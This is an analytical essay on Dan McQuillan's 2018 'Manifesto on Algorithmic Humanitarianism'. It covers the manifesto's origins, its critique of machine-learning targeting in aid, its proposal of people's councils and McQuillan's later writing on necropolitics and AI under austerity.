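# Dan McQuillan's "Manifesto on Algorithmic Humanitarianism" (2018)

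## How the manifesto was written and published in 2018

In 2018, Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, published the "Manifesto on Algorithmic Humanitarianism", a short text on the use of machine learning in humanitarian aid. Machine learning fits a mathematical model to past data so that the model can classify or predict new cases. McQuillan expected aid agencies to use it to decide whom to help. He argued that it would deepen the colonial side of their work even if they removed bias from their data, and he proposed "people's councils", face-to-face assemblies where people could contest machine decisions. He was forecasting, and he named no AI system that an aid agency was then running.

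Humanitarian agencies bring food, shelter, medicine and money to people caught in war, famine or disaster. Some, such as the refugee agency UNHCR and the World Food Programme, belong to the United Nations, while others are charities or part of the Red Cross. They say they follow four principles, which *Lost in digital translation*, an article on those principles in the digital age, lists as humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. Impartiality means giving aid by need alone, and neutrality means taking no side in a conflict. Neutrality is partly practical, since fighters on both sides have to let aid trucks through.

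McQuillan's manifesto mentions only neutrality and "universality", and universality is not one of the four humanitarian principles. It is one of the seven principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, where it means that the movement is worldwide and its national societies are equals. McQuillan meant something closer to impartiality. In a prose version of the manifesto, *AI used by humanitarian organisations could deepen neocolonial tendencies* (2018), he described a belief that aid is unbiased and goes to people regardless of the local situation.

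By 2018 "digital humanitarianism" covered most uses of digital technology and data in emergencies, whether by agencies, companies or volunteers. Early enthusiasm focused on the volunteers. Patrick Meier's book *Digital Humanitarians*, which Bhakti Shringarpure discussed in the magazine Warscapes, presented them as ordinary people who mobilise online to work with international organisations. Geber (2018) illustrated the range of uses with two cases in *Machine-mediated humanitarianism*, a blog post from that February. In 2016, Amnesty International used machine learning to find inhabited places in hundreds of thousands of satellite images of Darfur, and almost 30,000 volunteers then searched those images for signs of burned villages. The second case was biometric registration in refugee camps, where agencies, often with firms such as Mastercard, required refugees to tie their identity to the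 benefits they received. Geber granted that the scans reduce theft and hoarding, but objected that refugees are in no position to refuse them.

### McQuillan's earlier work

According to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, McQuillan took a doctorate in experimental particle physics, then worked with people with learning disabilities and mental health problems, created websites with asylum seekers, and ran "social innovation camps" in Georgia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. He also held digital posts in the National Health Service and at Amnesty, where he was Director of E-communications, according to a festival biography, transmediale's *Dan McQuillan*. These jobs were close to relief work but not part of it. In 2018 he was Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing. By March 2026 he was Senior Lecturer in Critical AI, according to the notice for his webinar *AI is a Morbid Symptom of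 the Interregnum* (2026).

The manifesto draws on an idea McQuillan had developed three years earlier in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (McQuillan, 2015). A state of exception, as the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben uses the term, is a situation in which a government suspends the law but power still acts with the force of law. Martial law is the standard example, and the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay is a recent one. McQuillan took two features of it from Agamben. The first is "force-of", meaning that an action can bind people as a law does without being law. The second is "being-outside and yet belonging", in which a system excludes people but still has power over them.

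In McQuillan's argument, companies and states collect traces of what people do, and data-mining finds correlations in them. Institutions treat these correlations as predictions and act before the predicted thing has happened, which he called preemption. People are then penalised without a court weighing any evidence, and perhaps nobody can explain why the model picked them. In Chicago, an algorithm used arrest records, drug offences and known associates to draw up a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting. A police commander visited them to warn them, and at least one worried that the visit would make the neighbours suspect them of informing. McQuillan also used the example of the American no-fly list. People usually learn that they are on it when they try to board a plane, and they can only find out whether they have been removed by trying again.

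The heat list fits McQuillan's argument closely. The no-fly list shows how hard it is to contest a preemptive decision, but officials at the Terrorist Screening Centre compile it, and McQuillan did not show that a learned model had any part in their choices. He also cited Facebook closing accounts and the payday lender Wonga scoring applicants on thousands of data points. Calling these "states of exception" stretches the term, since a lender that turns someone down has not suspended the law. McQuillan's own phrase for the cumulative effect, "continuous partial states of exception", is looser than Agamben's concept.

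He still concluded from it that privacy and data protection law might be useful as a tactic but were futile as a strategy, because opaque inferences defeat due process and a state of exception is by definition beyond the law's reach. He looked instead to people acting for themselves. One of his models was the eighteenth-century English food rioters, who seized grain, sold it at a price they thought affordable and generally gave the money to the owner. The people's councils in the manifesto come from the same preference.

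In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, McQuillan (2017) argued that data science revives a belief, which he traced through Copernicus and Galileo, in a hidden mathematical order superior to what the senses report, and that its results can therefore outweigh what people say about their own lives. He called this neoplatonism "machinic" because its calculations feed directly into decisions about people.

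### The symposium of February 2018

Neither article was about aid. McQuillan's turn to the subject was most likely prompted by a one-day symposium at Goldsmiths on 16 February 2018. Its organiser was Mirca Madianou, a media scholar there who later coined the term "technocolonialism" for the way digital technology in aid reworks colonial relations of power. The programme, Goldsmiths' *Reimagining Digital Humanitarianism* (2018), starts from a 2012 United Nations publication on humanitarianism in a networked age and notes that systematic evidence about the consequences was still scarce. The speakers included both practitioners and critics. They were Mike Walton (UNHCR), Amy Rhoades (International Organization for Migration), Christina Bennett and Larissa Fast (Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank), Mark Latonero (the research institute Data & Society) and Geber.

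McQuillan is on the list of speakers, but the programme gives no titles for the talks and Goldsmiths' later account of the day does not mention the manifesto, so it is unconfirmed that he presented it there. There is some evidence that he did. The subject matches, and the prose version followed within ten weeks. The day also ended with a film by Sue Clayton about children in Calais, and the manifesto uses Calais as its example of people organising aid for themselves, though by then it was an obvious example to anyone in Britain who followed the refugee crisis.

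The text also reads like a script for a talk. "In conclusion" has its own numbered line, and McQuillan uses phrases like "I suggest" and "in my opinion". His talk *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, which he gave at Goldsmiths on 1 April 2019, has much the same structure, with short sections under terse lower-case headings. The first heading in both is "intro".

### The form of the text

KIM, a research group on AI and media philosophy at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design (HfG), keeps a full, undated copy that credits McQuillan's own website. In this copy, the manifesto has 123 numbered lines in seven parts: "intro" (18 lines), "maths" (20), "reasoning" (20), "production" (20), "decolonial" (17), "people's councils" (15) and "close" (13). The numbering restarts in each part.

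Sentences in the manifesto often run over two or three lines, so most lines are not separate theses. The definition of humanitarianism, for instance, begins in one line and finishes in the next. Other lines stand alone and assume background knowledge. The line "This is machine learning as biopower" appears without an explanation of "biopower", Michel Foucault's term for power that works by managing the life of populations, and the manifesto never names Foucault. It does name six other thinkers: the philosopher Miranda Fricker, the political theorist Hannah Arendt, the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway, the German anarchist Gustav Landauer, the French philosopher Alain Badiou and Agamben. There are no references, and a reader who wants the reasoning behind a line usually has to go to the articles.

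McQuillan evidently drew on those articles when writing the manifesto. The two lines that explain "force-of" repeat a sentence from McQuillan's 2015 article word for word, and the lines on a hidden layer of reality that is "ontologically superior" are nearly verbatim from the 2017 article. Goldsmiths also lists a 2018 journal article, "People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning", which discusses the remedy at greater length. The manifesto's contribution to this body of work is to apply its ideas to aid agencies.

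### Circulation, and the newspaper version

The numbered text appeared on McQuillan's own site and on openDemocracy, a British website for political writing, which a post on the art platform e-flux credits as its source. The date of openDemocracy's publication is uncertain, and its author page, openDemocracy's *Dan McQuillan*, lists only "Towards an anti-fascist AI". The e-flux post, e-flux Conversations' *Manifesto on Algorithmic Humanitarianism*, is also undated. It summarises the manifesto as a call to identify and counteract the biases of machine learning. This misreads the manifesto. In the first few lines of the excerpt printed below the summary, McQuillan grants that agencies will guard against biased data and says that the deeper effect lies elsewhere.

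Bookforum, an American book review, put the manifesto first in a list of links about algorithms. The list is undated, but another link in it concerns California's decision to end cash bail, which the governor signed into law at the end of August 2018, so Bookforum was still directing readers to the manifesto that autumn or later.

Far more people probably read the argument in prose. McQuillan rewrote it for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, and the science news site Phys.org carried that version on 24 April 2018. The Independent reprinted it on 2 May as *How can AI help in a humanitarian crisis?* (2018), a headline that sounds more hopeful than the article. On 3 May Small Wars Journal, which covers insurgency and irregular warfare, posted the opening paragraphs under the same headline, *How Can AI Help in a Humanitarian Crisis?* (2018). The excerpt ends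 just before the criticism starts, so anyone who did not click through read only why AI appeals to humanitarians.

The prose version keeps the order of the argument and many of the sentences. McQuillan removed all six thinkers, along with the state of exception, biopower and neoplatonism, but kept some of the ideas without their names. He still warns, for example, that calculation can end up counting for more than testimony. He replaced the theory with an example from the United States, where, he wrote, some jurisdictions deny bail to an arrested person if an algorithm predicts reoffending. This overstates the algorithm's role, since such scores usually go to a judge who makes the decision. The example is also an odd choice for an article about aid, given that he cut the manifesto's references to the rubble of Haiti after the earthquake, a refugee in a freezing factory near the Serbian-Croatian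 border, and volunteers in Calais who cook for hundreds between bouts of tear gas.

The prose version in The Independent kept the manifesto's criticism but hardly any of its proposed remedy. It cut the material on people's councils most. The manifesto has a fifteen-line part on them, but the prose version mentions them only in its last sentence, as "approaches such as people's councils", without explaining what such a council is or does.

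The rewriting improved the text in some ways. McQuillan now wrote that algorithms would separate "the deserving and the undeserving" as they allocate or withhold resources, which is much plainer than the manifesto's "cybernetic exclusions", and he used the phrase again in his 2019 talk. The Phys.org copy also connects the argument to what agencies were doing at the time. It embeds a tweet of 9 April 2018 from the World Food Programme's innovation unit promoting AI as a way to augment human capacity against hunger. Near the end, it links to a notice from IRIN, a humanitarian news agency, about a March event on the sector's "MeToo moment". Both versions close with McQuillan's prediction that AI would drive the next generation of humanitarian scandals, which is somewhat more pointed because aid organisations were then facing a scandal over sexual abuse by their staff.

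Few scholarly works, if any, appear to cite the manifesto. McQuillan's notes to the 2019 talk refer to the neoplatonism article but not the manifesto, and the publication list on his staff page omits it. In the opening pages of *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), a study of how algorithms came to seem the answer to many problems of government, Aradau and Blanke discuss a model that Save the Children developed to predict the scale and duration of forced displacement. The model is close to the kind of system McQuillan had forecast, but they introduce it without mentioning him.

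## What the manifesto argues about machine learning, refugees and colonial power

McQuillan starts with mathematics because he thinks the politics of machine learning follow from how it works. He compares machine learning to a school exercise in which students fit a straight line to points, making the total distance between the line and the points as small as possible. Machine learning does this with many more measurements. A "cost function" adds up how far the model's predictions are from known outcomes, and the computer adjusts the model until it can't reduce that total any further.

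Suppose an aid agency can support 300 of the 1,000 households in a district. It cannot measure every household's consumption, so it takes a sample of similar households and records each one's monthly consumption and some simple facts, such as the number of children, the roof material and whether the family owns a motorcycle. If *y* is a household's measured consumption and *ŷ* is the model's prediction, a common cost function is the sum of (*y* − *ŷ*)² over the sample. The computer chooses the weights for these facts that make the sum smallest. The agency then collects the same facts from all 1,000 households, predicts their consumption and supports the 300 with the lowest predictions. The example is invented, but *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) describes predicting consumption and applying a threshold as a widely used way to allocate cash transfers.

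Suppose that 90 of the 300 chosen households are not among the 300 poorest. Then 90 of the poorest households miss out. The exclusion error, which is the share of households eligible under the programme's own criterion that receive no aid, is 90/300, or 30%. A lottery would do much worse, missing 210 on average. Still, about one in eight of the 700 households that the agency rejects is among the poorest. One of these 90 households has a metal roof, which the model treats as a sign of wealth, although another charity gave the family that roof after a flood.

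McQuillan writes that the only intelligence in such a system is of the military kind, "that is, targeting". Aid workers also use "targeting" to mean deciding who receives limited aid, though he does not mention this. He develops the military comparison in his May 2018 journal article on people's councils, where he notes that American drone operators have killed unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. The agency in the example also acts on a pattern, but it knows where the family lives and can go back and ask about the roof.

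McQuillan's claim that there is "no intelligence in Artificial Intelligence" now looks wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McQuillan correctly described training as minimising a cost function, but he was wrong to conclude that it could not produce intelligence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) traces the intelligence of current models to training a predictor in this way on a very large body of data.

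Most of the manifesto does not depend on that conclusion. Even a brilliant model would not make it easier for the family with the metal roof to object. Opacity also remains a problem. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the proof almost unreadable by humans. Mathematicians can still trust it because software checked it against a fixed statement. An agency cannot check its choice of households this way because people disagree about which choices are right.

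### When a score counts for more than testimony

McQuillan objects that machine learning is opaque, meaning that people can't necessarily translate a model's output into reasons. This is true of neural networks, which pass data through so many layers of weighted sums that an engineer can read every weight and still not know what they mean together. The model in the example is much less opaque, since an official could see at once that the family lost its place because of its roof. McQuillan doesn't discuss this difference, and names logistic regression, a fairly readable method, alongside neural networks. The difference may not matter much to the family, because they can't understand even a simple formula if nobody shows it to them.

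The problem is more serious when the family objects. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) described a kind of "epistemic injustice" in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of his race. McQuillan acknowledges that Fricker meant social prejudice, but he replaces it with calculation. An official may believe the score over the person without being prejudiced against them.

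This changes the concept a good deal. Everyone in the district has a reason to claim to be poor, and the model is right about most of the households it ranks as too well off for support, so it is not unfair for an official to give weight to the score. But the family with the metal roof can explain the model's error in one sentence. The injustice begins when the official has nowhere to record that explanation or treats the score as final.

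According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their experience. A family that does not know roofs count has a similar problem. It cannot think to object that its roof was a gift, although it lacks information more than concepts.

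Philosophers have since found cases outside humanitarian aid. For example, *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) cites Pozzi's study of scores from American prescription-monitoring programmes. People often treat these scores as a sign of a patient's trustworthiness, so a biased score can discredit a patient who is telling the truth. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), Byrnes and Spear coined the term "algorithmic epistemic injustice" in 2023, five years after McQuillan described the problem.

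McQuillan also expects the numbers to appeal to aid agencies, many of which plan projects with a "logframe", a table of activities, expected outputs and indicators. A model's makers can test it on data they held back from training, which produces figures that suit such a table. The agency could, for example, report an exclusion error of 30% to its donors. That figure is useful, but the family can learn nothing from it about its own case, and it rests on the assumption that low consumption is the right measure of need. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) added that the outcome a model optimises is a distant proxy for the policy goal, and that models fail when conditions change. Emergencies change conditions, so a model that the agency fitted before a flood may be at its worst in the weeks after it.

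### From classification to exception

McQuillan next argues that machine learning is "performative", meaning that repeated classification helps to produce the groups it describes. Before the agency runs its model, the district has poorer and richer households but no group of 300 eligible ones. Afterwards, the eligible families have money and a card, their neighbours know who they are, and others may hide a motorcycle before the next survey. The ranking can also distort later data. If the agency follows up only the families it supports, it never learns about the 90 it missed, and its next model may repeat the mistake. McQuillan calls this "biopower", because the agency keeps people alive by managing them as a population and draws that population's boundaries to fit its own needs.

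McQuillan's claim that machine learning systems "produce new subjects" holds if it means that classification creates an administrative group, with real consequences for its members. A clerk with a paper form does much of this too. The phrase suggests something stronger, that the system remakes the people themselves, but McQuillan gives no evidence for that, and the 90 families were poor before anyone made a prediction about them.

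He then calls preemption "effect without cause" because the model contains only correlations. This objection only slightly weakens the case for the household ranking, because the agency needs accurate predictions to find out who is poor now but does not need to know why they are poor. For example, owning a motorcycle can be a good sign of wealth without causing it.

To act well on a forecast, the agency has to know what its own action will change, which it cannot learn from a correlation. If it predicts that the families in one settlement will leave within three months and cuts deliveries there to avoid waste, they may leave because the food has stopped, and the prediction will look correct. Some targeting also needs causal knowledge, because the poorest family is not always the one that would gain most from a grant. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited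 Resources* (2024) cites earlier work on choosing between deprivation and impact.

The manifesto forecasts that the result will be "algorithmic states of exception", in which agencies exercise something like the force of law by allocating and withholding resources. The phrase fits better in a camp where people are not allowed to work or leave and depend on one agency for food. It is an exaggeration when a charity turns down a family that has other income and access to a court.

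But an agency with money for 300 households has to turn away 700 whether it uses a model, a committee or a lottery. Since every method draws a line, the objection has to rest on who drew it and whether the people outside it can contest it. The agency also has some choice over how sharp the line is. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* notes that many programmes pay either nothing or one fixed sum, and also studies transfers of varying size. With graded payments, household 301 would receive slightly less than household 300 instead of nothing.

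An example from McQuillan's article on people's councils shows that being able to contest a decision matters more than the technique used to make it. Under Australia's "robodebt" scheme, the government used an automated calculation to raise welfare debts against thousands of people, who then had to prove the calculation wrong. It relied largely on averaging annual income, not on machine learning.

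McQuillan rejects the obvious safeguard, a "humanitarian-in-the-loop" who reviews the choices, on the ground that the human and the technical already shape each other. The manifesto gives no further argument. In the 2021 chapter, McQuillan argues more convincingly that people working inside such systems become careless because they are in no position to challenge judgements that look empirical. An officer with 700 rejections to review by Friday probably would become careless, but one with time to visit families and money to spend might not. If the agency paid for 30 extra places and its officers filled them with 30 of the 90 missed families, the exclusion error would fall from 30% to 20%. The claim that nobody can humanise the process is therefore too strong. However, these officers would still be correcting errors by the agency's criterion, and could not decide that illness should count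 for more than consumption.

### Knowledge from elsewhere

McQuillan's claim about colonial power centres on where that criterion comes from. The manifesto says that machine learning will "amplify the colonial aspects of humanitarianism", but doesn't say what those aspects are. The newspaper version is clearer. It argues that algorithms put abstract knowledge "generated elsewhere" ahead of what local people know, and let the powerful determine what happens to people "at the periphery" without controlling them directly. In the example, staff at a head office chose consumption as the measure, decided which facts to collect from the households and set the cut-off.

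Head offices already did all this with paper forms. To show that machine learning amplifies it, McQuillan would need to show that agencies that use models listen less to local judgement or find their criteria harder to revise. Both are plausible, but he gives no example of either. He also ignores the power that some local people have over others. If the alternative to the model is a headman who favours his relatives, the model may be fairer to the families he dislikes.

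Agencies often answer this kind of criticism by asking recipients for feedback. McQuillan dismisses that too. He thinks participation trains people to be suitable recipients, and he expects every contact with a "client" to become training data. If the family with the metal roof rings a helpline, for example, the agency might log the call and give less weight to roofs in next year's model. Other families would benefit, but this one would get neither money nor an answer. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) calls such treatment "epistemic objectification", which means using someone as a mere source of information and ignoring their reasons and standing.

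Others who share McQuillan's worry are more hopeful about participation. Roberts and Zheng (2022), in *Datafication Dehumanisation and Participation*, argue that development projects can avoid tokenism, partly by tracing how much each group participates at every stage. CDAC Network's *Why we urgently need a humanitarian manifesto for AI*, which followed an event in March 2024, complains that people in crises have been absent from discussions of how AI is designed and governed. McQuillan would not be satisfied if agencies simply invited them into these discussions. But he doesn't distinguish between asking people for their opinions and giving them a vote, and his objection is much stronger against only asking for opinions.

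McQuillan proposes starting from standpoint theory, which holds that people's knowledge depends on their position in society. According to the theory, disadvantaged people can notice things the privileged miss, so research should begin from their lives. Feminist scholars developed the theory, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains that many of them started from women's experience, particularly of caring work. McQuillan pairs it with Donna Haraway's "situated knowledge", which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines as knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. Haraway opposed it to the "view from nowhere", the supposed ability to see the world from no particular position. Rebus Community's *Feminist Epistemologies* points out that there may still be universal truths, but that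 humans cannot perceive them from such a neutral vantage point.

The metal roof is a small example of what a standpoint can add, because the family knows something that nobody at head office thought to ask. But the family does not know how poor the other 999 households are, which the agency can at least estimate from its survey. Standpoint theory gives a good reason to let residents help decide what counts as need, but less reason to distrust the comparison between households once they have decided.

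### What the manifesto says about refugees

Although the manifesto is about humanitarian aid, McQuillan writes little about the people who receive it. The word "refugee" appears once, when he writes that no refugee in the freezing factory near the Serbian border with Croatia will soon be signing up for computer scientist Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. He seems to mean that free courses will not give people in that position a say over the technology. He also asks how machine learning looks from the rubble of Haiti's earthquake or from "an IDP camp". Internally displaced persons (IDPs) have fled their homes without crossing a border, so they are not legally refugees.

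In the line on Calais, McQuillan does not say whether the people who arranged the warehouse space, van deliveries and food were migrants, volunteers or both. He quotes no displaced people in the manifesto. In The Independent's version, refugees come up only in a picture caption, a question about what AI will add to the "disciplinary ordering" of the camp.

The article on people's councils has a closer example, though a government ran the system. McQuillan reports that in Australian immigration detention, a risk assessment tool automatically categorised every detainee and determined whether they should wear manacles to a hospital appointment. This example would have suited the manifesto better than parole or Ocado's grocery deliveries, which it mentions.

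### People's councils

The manifesto proposes people's councils to counter opaque computation with open argument, and the absence of a human subject with face-to-face meetings. The May 2018 article adds that everyone would have an equal say, as in the popular assemblies of ancient Athens. Councils on the same subject, such as borders or social care, would form regional councils and send deputies whom they could recall. McQuillan calls the proposal speculative.

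McQuillan's best argument for assemblies comes from a dispute about software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, which makes the software, said the scores were fair because they meant the same for both races. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white people and 61% of black people reoffended. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that 42% of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, against 22% of white defendants who did not reoffend. If re-arrest rates differ between the groups, an imperfect model cannot in general meet both standards of fairness. An aid agency would face a similar conflict if herders in its district were poorer on average than farmers. Somebody has to decide which errors matter more, and no calculation can settle that. McQuillan makes a good case for giving the people affected a part in the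 decision, though an elected committee might serve as well as an assembly.

The article gives two main precedents. People who used mental health services set up patients' councils because psychiatrists had discounted their accounts of their own experience. The councils got those accounts considered alongside the professionals'. In 1976, shop stewards at the arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan for the company to make socially useful products instead of weapons, including heat pumps, solar cells, wind turbines and hybrid power packs. Management rejected the plan, and the workers did not win control even though the company needed their labour. Many of the ideas later became mainstream.

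In the manifesto, McQuillan argues that councils should go beyond securing a hearing and create alternative structures, an idea he takes from Landauer. He closes by calling for a "rupture with current instantiations of machine learning", which he compares to what Alain Badiou calls an Event, an unpredictable break that makes a new truth visible. He wants the result to differ from Google in the way that the Balkan aid convoys of the 1990s differed from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would require people to be "committed", which is hard to reconcile with neutrality, and he does not discuss what aid workers would do at a checkpoint if they gave neutrality up. He is milder in the article, where he denies that machine learning is inherently bad and hopes that councils can reclaim it.

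If the 1,000 households lived in a refugee camp and had a council, the council could decide that illness or recent arrival should count as need, and remove the roof question from the survey. It could also vote to share the money equally. Each household would then get 30% of the planned sum, 700 households would be better off than under the ranking, and the poorest might not have enough to eat. McQuillan does not say whether a majority may do this, how a minority that the majority dislikes would be protected, or how people who are ill or looking after small children would attend. He also does not say who would help the council question a model, or how long hungry people should wait while the council deliberates.

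Enforcing the council's decisions is harder still, because the agency holds the food, the money and the database, and the host government controls access to the camp. Refugees could refuse to register, but that would hurt them sooner than it hurt the agency. They could also embarrass the agency in front of its donors. The agency could agree beforehand to accept the council's decisions, which may be the most workable arrangement, but the council's power would then depend on the agency's permission, and McQuillan distrusts participation on those terms. People could instead run their own supplies, as in Calais, but supporters there could fill vans in Britain, a short ferry ride away, and most displacement camps have no such support nearby.

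## From states of exception to necropolitics, 2019 to 2026

A year after the manifesto, McQuillan turned from aid agencies to governments. "Towards an anti-fascist AI", a talk he gave in April 2019 and also published as an essay, was about "AI under austerity". After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments cut public services while more people needed them. McQuillan argued that officials liked AI because it promised to direct what was left to the right places, so that nobody had to question the cuts. The ranking of "the deserving and the undeserving", which he had mentioned in the newspaper version of the manifesto, became central to his argument.

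He also gave a new reason for thinking that such ranking hides politics. A model predicts by finding differences between people, so it cannot use anything they all share. If every family on an estate is poor because the local factory closed, the model ignores the closure, and the official gets a list of risky families that leaves out why they are poor. This objection is more damaging to a government than to an aid agency, because a government has some power over jobs, wages and its own budget.

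McQuillan expected AI to become the easiest way to run a "hostile environment", the name for the measures Theresa May introduced as British home secretary to make daily life difficult for migrants without legal status. In *Non-Fascist AI* (2019), a longer text from the same year, he attributed AI's authoritarian tendencies to a "resonance" between how it works and the political conditions around it. This claim is more careful than some of his later ones because it allows that the same model might do less harm under a different government.

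McQuillan's 2020 essay *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* describes more real cases. In Austria, an algorithm scored job seekers to decide who got help, and he reports that it discriminated against women and disabled people. In the Netherlands, the SyRI system combined government databases to list people suspected of housing or benefit fraud. High water use, for example, might suggest that someone who claimed as a single person was living with a partner. The authorities ran SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The ruling counts against McQuillan's long-held view that the law is of little use in such cases.

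In the essay, McQuillan also writes that an automated welfare state devoted to economic success would end by optimising out the "useless eaters", a Nazi term for disabled people. He points to suicides among disabled people in Britain whom the authorities had reclassified as fit for work. The study he cites is about the recession of 2008 to 2010, not the fit-for-work assessments. A later study by the same lead author, Ben Barr, did find that the assessments were associated with about 590 additional suicides in England. But human assessors made those judgements, using a points system that involved no machine learning.

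In his 2021 chapter, McQuillan warned of eugenic arguments that some people "should be left to die" to protect the economy or the planet. He thought such arguments were already emerging in reactions to Covid-19. By then he had developed most of his later argument, but the word "necropolitics" does not appear in the openDemocracy essay, the 2020 essay or the 2021 chapter. He seems to have adopted it in his 2022 book *Resisting AI*.

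### What Mbembe meant by necropolitics

The Cameroonian political theorist Achille Mbembe introduced the term "necropolitics" in a 2003 essay. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Achille Mbembe* (2020), he returned to it in a 2016 French book, which appeared in English in 2019 as *Necropolitics*. He built on Foucault, who contrasted the old power of kings to kill or let live with the modern state's power to "make live" and "let die". A modern state keeps people alive with measures such as vaccination, sewers and insurance, and lets them die by withholding those measures.

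Mbembe doubted that biopower was enough to explain modern killing, so he related it to the state of exception and the state of siege. In a siege, soldiers cut a town off from the world, commanders decide for themselves whom to shoot, and the whole population counts as the enemy. In *New Books* (2020), an excerpt from the English edition, Mbembe writes that sovereignty is largely the power to dictate "who is able to live and who must die".

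Mbembe also went back to the colonies, whereas Agamben's central example was the Nazi camp. Henao Castro explains in *Necropolitics* that Mbembe saw modern slavery as one of the first experiments in biopolitics, and the plantation and the penal colony as the first modern states of exception. Mbembe's main contemporary case was the Israeli occupation of Gaza and the West Bank. He called places where whole populations live in such conditions "death-worlds".

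McQuillan glosses necropolitics as "making live/letting die", which is almost word for word Foucault's formula for biopower. The manifesto already used biopower, so on this gloss the new term adds nothing. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an extract from the book, gives a better, fuller definition. It describes "organized neglect", in which a state deliberately keeps housing or health care scarce and so exposes people to harm it could have prevented. *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (McQuillan, 2023) defines necropolitics in terms much closer to Mbembe's, as the use of power to dictate how some may live and how some must die.

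With these fuller definitions, Mbembe's concept gives McQuillan two ideas he lacked in 2018: that rulers are responsible for deaths they allow, and that their methods come from colonial rule. The manifesto badly needed the second. But by the time McQuillan took up a theory of colonial power, he had stopped writing mainly about aid to poorer countries. Nearly all the cases in the extract come from Europe and the United States.

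### From scarcity to the camp

The extract starts with scarcity, as a government cuts its budget and uses AI to ration what remains. The AI ranks people and draws a "decision boundary" between classes, such as eligible and ineligible. People classed as ineligible may lose a service without learning why, or even that a score was responsible. McQuillan calls this an algorithmic state of exception, as he did in the manifesto.

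He then adds "securitisation", a term from international relations for when politicians present something as a threat to society's existence so that extreme measures seem reasonable. He expects institutions to justify harsher exclusions by treating people with bad scores as such a threat. Next he draws on Agamben, who used "bare life" for people stripped of political and civil standing and saw the camp as the place where the exception becomes permanent. McQuillan predicts a "virtual camp" that has no fence because automated decisions can exclude people anywhere. In the last step of his argument, institutions come to see the effects of poverty as faults in the person and treat that person as disposable.

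Each step is possible, but McQuillan doesn't show that one leads to the next. Governments often ration services by ranking people, and most don't then build camps. Whether they go further depends on elections, courts and the press, and the court in The Hague stopped the sequence early. McQuillan writes that a severe enough social crisis would by itself bring about "machinic eugenics", but he doesn't say how severe it would have to be or why some countries would resist.

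McQuillan discusses refugees more here than in the manifesto. He names the Moria camp in Greece and the "Jungle", the informal settlement at Calais, as places of bare life. He says that Italy forces asylum seekers into a legal limbo without state support. He reports that, under Britain's hostile environment, the National Health Service charges people 150% of the cost of their treatment if their immigration status bars them from public funds, and that those who do not pay face threats of deportation.

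The manifesto used Calais as an example of self-organised aid, but McQuillan later describes it as a place of "bare life", where people have lost their political existence. Both descriptions are partly true, but the later one leaves out the organising, which was the more hopeful and more unusual part of his earlier account.

McQuillan does not claim that AI played a part in any of these four cases. He presents them as exceptions that governments had already created, and expects AI to spread the same cruelty from borders into everyday life. This reverses the manifesto's forecast that AI would change how agencies treated people in camps. He now uses the camp as a model of how institutions will treat everyone else. He could have cited a closer example from the British Home Office, which used an algorithm to sort visa applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. It stopped using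 the algorithm in August 2020 in response to a legal challenge.

### What AI did in these cases

The extract's best evidence that AI itself excludes people is NarxCare, an American analytics platform that gives patients an overdose risk score based on medical and other records. Vets often prescribe opioids to dogs in the owner's name, so a sick pet can raise the owner's score. McQuillan reports that hospitals and doctors have denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis because of their scores. He adds that many states make doctors and pharmacists consult such databases under threat of professional sanction, so much of the score's influence comes from the law.

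McQuillan's other cases are less clear. Airbnb has cited "security reasons" for banning users with excellent reviews. He suspects the bans come from software that scores people partly on their associates, but the company refuses to confirm this. Police responding to alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones and algorithms that detects gunshots, arrive expecting an armed person, and McQuillan connects such encounters with the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo in Chicago. This is the only case in the extract in which he ties an individual death to an algorithmic system, although a human analyst decides whether to send the police, and an officer fired the shot.

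McQuillan's examples with the most deaths are the ones that had least to do with AI. He discusses British guidelines from the first wave of Covid-19 that classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail" and so gave them lower priority for ventilators. He also cites an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity. People made those policies without AI. He also reports that none of the hundreds of AI tools developed for Covid-19 made any real difference, so the pandemic is an odd central example for an argument about what AI does. It is good evidence that a rich state will accept preventable deaths, which his forecast depends on, but it shows little about whether AI would increase them.

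McQuillan often conflates the budget, which determines how many people go without, with the model, which determines only who they are. In 2023 he wrote that "AI can decide which humans are disposable", though by his own account governments had made people disposable long before.

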